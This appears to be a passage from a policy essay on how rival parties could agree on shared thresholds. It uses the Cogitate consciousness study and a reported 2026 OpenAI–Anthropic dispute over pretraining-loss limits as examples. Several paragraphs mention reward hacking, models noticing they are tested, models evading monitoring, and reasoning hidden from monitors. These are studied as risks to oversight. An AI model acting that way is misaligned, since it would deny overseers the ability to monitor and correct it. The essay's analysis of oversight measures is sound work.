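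The participants had a common purpose in Popper's sense, since they all wanted accurate forecasts and listened to each other for weeks. This helped them agree on a question, but its answer would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. Much of that disagreement was about how the world works over many decades, which no test by 2030 could settle.

The two groups might still have agreed on a policy. Under the formula for weighing harm against delay, someone who puts the probability of harm at 20% should block an action if the harm is more than 4 times as bad as the delay, and at 0.12% the threshold rises to about 830 times. Most people would probably put human extinction well above both thresholds. The forecasts were about AI in general up to 2100, so they can't be applied to the release of a single model. But the example supports Sunstein, because two groups whose estimates differ by a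 factor of more than 160 could accept the same rule.

The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness, and each side risked having its theory refuted. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important role. Integrated information theory associates consciousness with a tightly connected network, mainly at the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers without a stake in either theory ran the study. They used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people who were looking at clearly visible pictures, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

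The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, were a problem for both theories. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised while the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

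Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that people might no longer have been paying conscious attention to a picture when it vanished. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed its successful predictions and pointed out that the electrodes covered only part of the relevant area. Outside the collaboration, 124 researchers had already signed a 2023 letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the study tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas.

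Popper would see some of these replies as possible rescues of the theory, which would need tests of their own. But the agreement held in one important respect, because the two sides broadly accepted that the particular predictions had failed. They disagreed about how much each failure mattered to the theory. A developer could likewise accept that Heron completed the attack and still have general confidence in its models. The scientists could leave their disagreement unresolved, but a developer and an assessor also need a rule for what happens to the release.

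Both studies were also easier than a test of a commercial model. The participants risked some embarrassment and perhaps their reputations, but none of them had a product to launch. The studies are evidence that opponents can design a fair test, but much weaker evidence that a company would accept the result when billions of dollars depended on it.

### The dispute over perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in November and December 2026 raises the same question about a shared threshold. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling on developers to agree on common measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one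 in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) explains how the limits would work. Each company would promise not to go past a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

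On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before a developer passes each limit. They consider perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for these limits, and want the first limit to depend on whether developers can monitor their models.

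Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own. But he objected to using loss as the limit, mainly because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's older models, with scores from a capability index Anthropic uses internally.

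| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures refute the claim that a limit on loss keeps capability below a given level.

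Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can lead to reward hacking or misaligned goals. He notes that among Anthropic's recent models, the larger ones scored better on an automated test of misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He adds that these scores are harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of being tested.

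Much of this was not in dispute, and hardly anyone is defending perplexity as a sufficient measure of capability. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki had accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right but prefers it to counting computing power.

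If the dispute is only about the measure, a combined limit should largely resolve it. The companies could agree to stop when a model's loss falls below 0.89 or its capability score rises above 145. That rule would have applied to GPT-4.5 and o3 but not to the other two models. A rule like this is compatible with Kaplan's own suggestions, which combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

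But the two companies also emphasise different aims. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. That risk depends on how good the finished model is at research, and a measurement taken before reinforcement learning is bound to miss much of that ability. OpenAI's first limit is about monitoring, where loss may be more useful. Kaplan concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

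Altman has a further aim. In a post reported by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He and Brockman think that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Someone who accepts this would want a limit on intelligence itself, even if every monitor worked and no model were improving itself. A developer that wanted only to prevent unsupervised self-improvement would have no reason to keep that limit once it had solved that problem.

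The present argument is mostly about the measure, but the companies could later disagree about the aim. They could find out now whether they do by agreeing on a test that compares two models with the same loss, one of which has had much more reinforcement learning. If the heavily trained model speeds up AI research more, loss is inadequate for Kaplan's purpose. If it is also much harder to monitor, loss is inadequate for OpenAI's first limit as well, and OpenAI should be willing to replace it. If OpenAI still wanted to keep the limit on loss because it considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, the two sides would know that they disagree about the aim.

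A shared limit could also bring the companies' interests closer, even if their aims still differ. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". This is the cost of delay in the formula, and much of it comes from rivals who carry on. Suppose a delay costs a developer 1 if it stops alone and 0.1 if everyone stops, while the harm from a dangerous model would cost it 9. If everyone stops, its limit falls from 10% to about 1.1%, close to that of the strict regulator. This works only if the developer trusts its rivals to stop too, and the post by Altman and Brockman leaves open who would enforce the limits. The post also gives no figure for the first limit and no test of whether a model can be monitored, so no one can yet show that either company has broken that limit.
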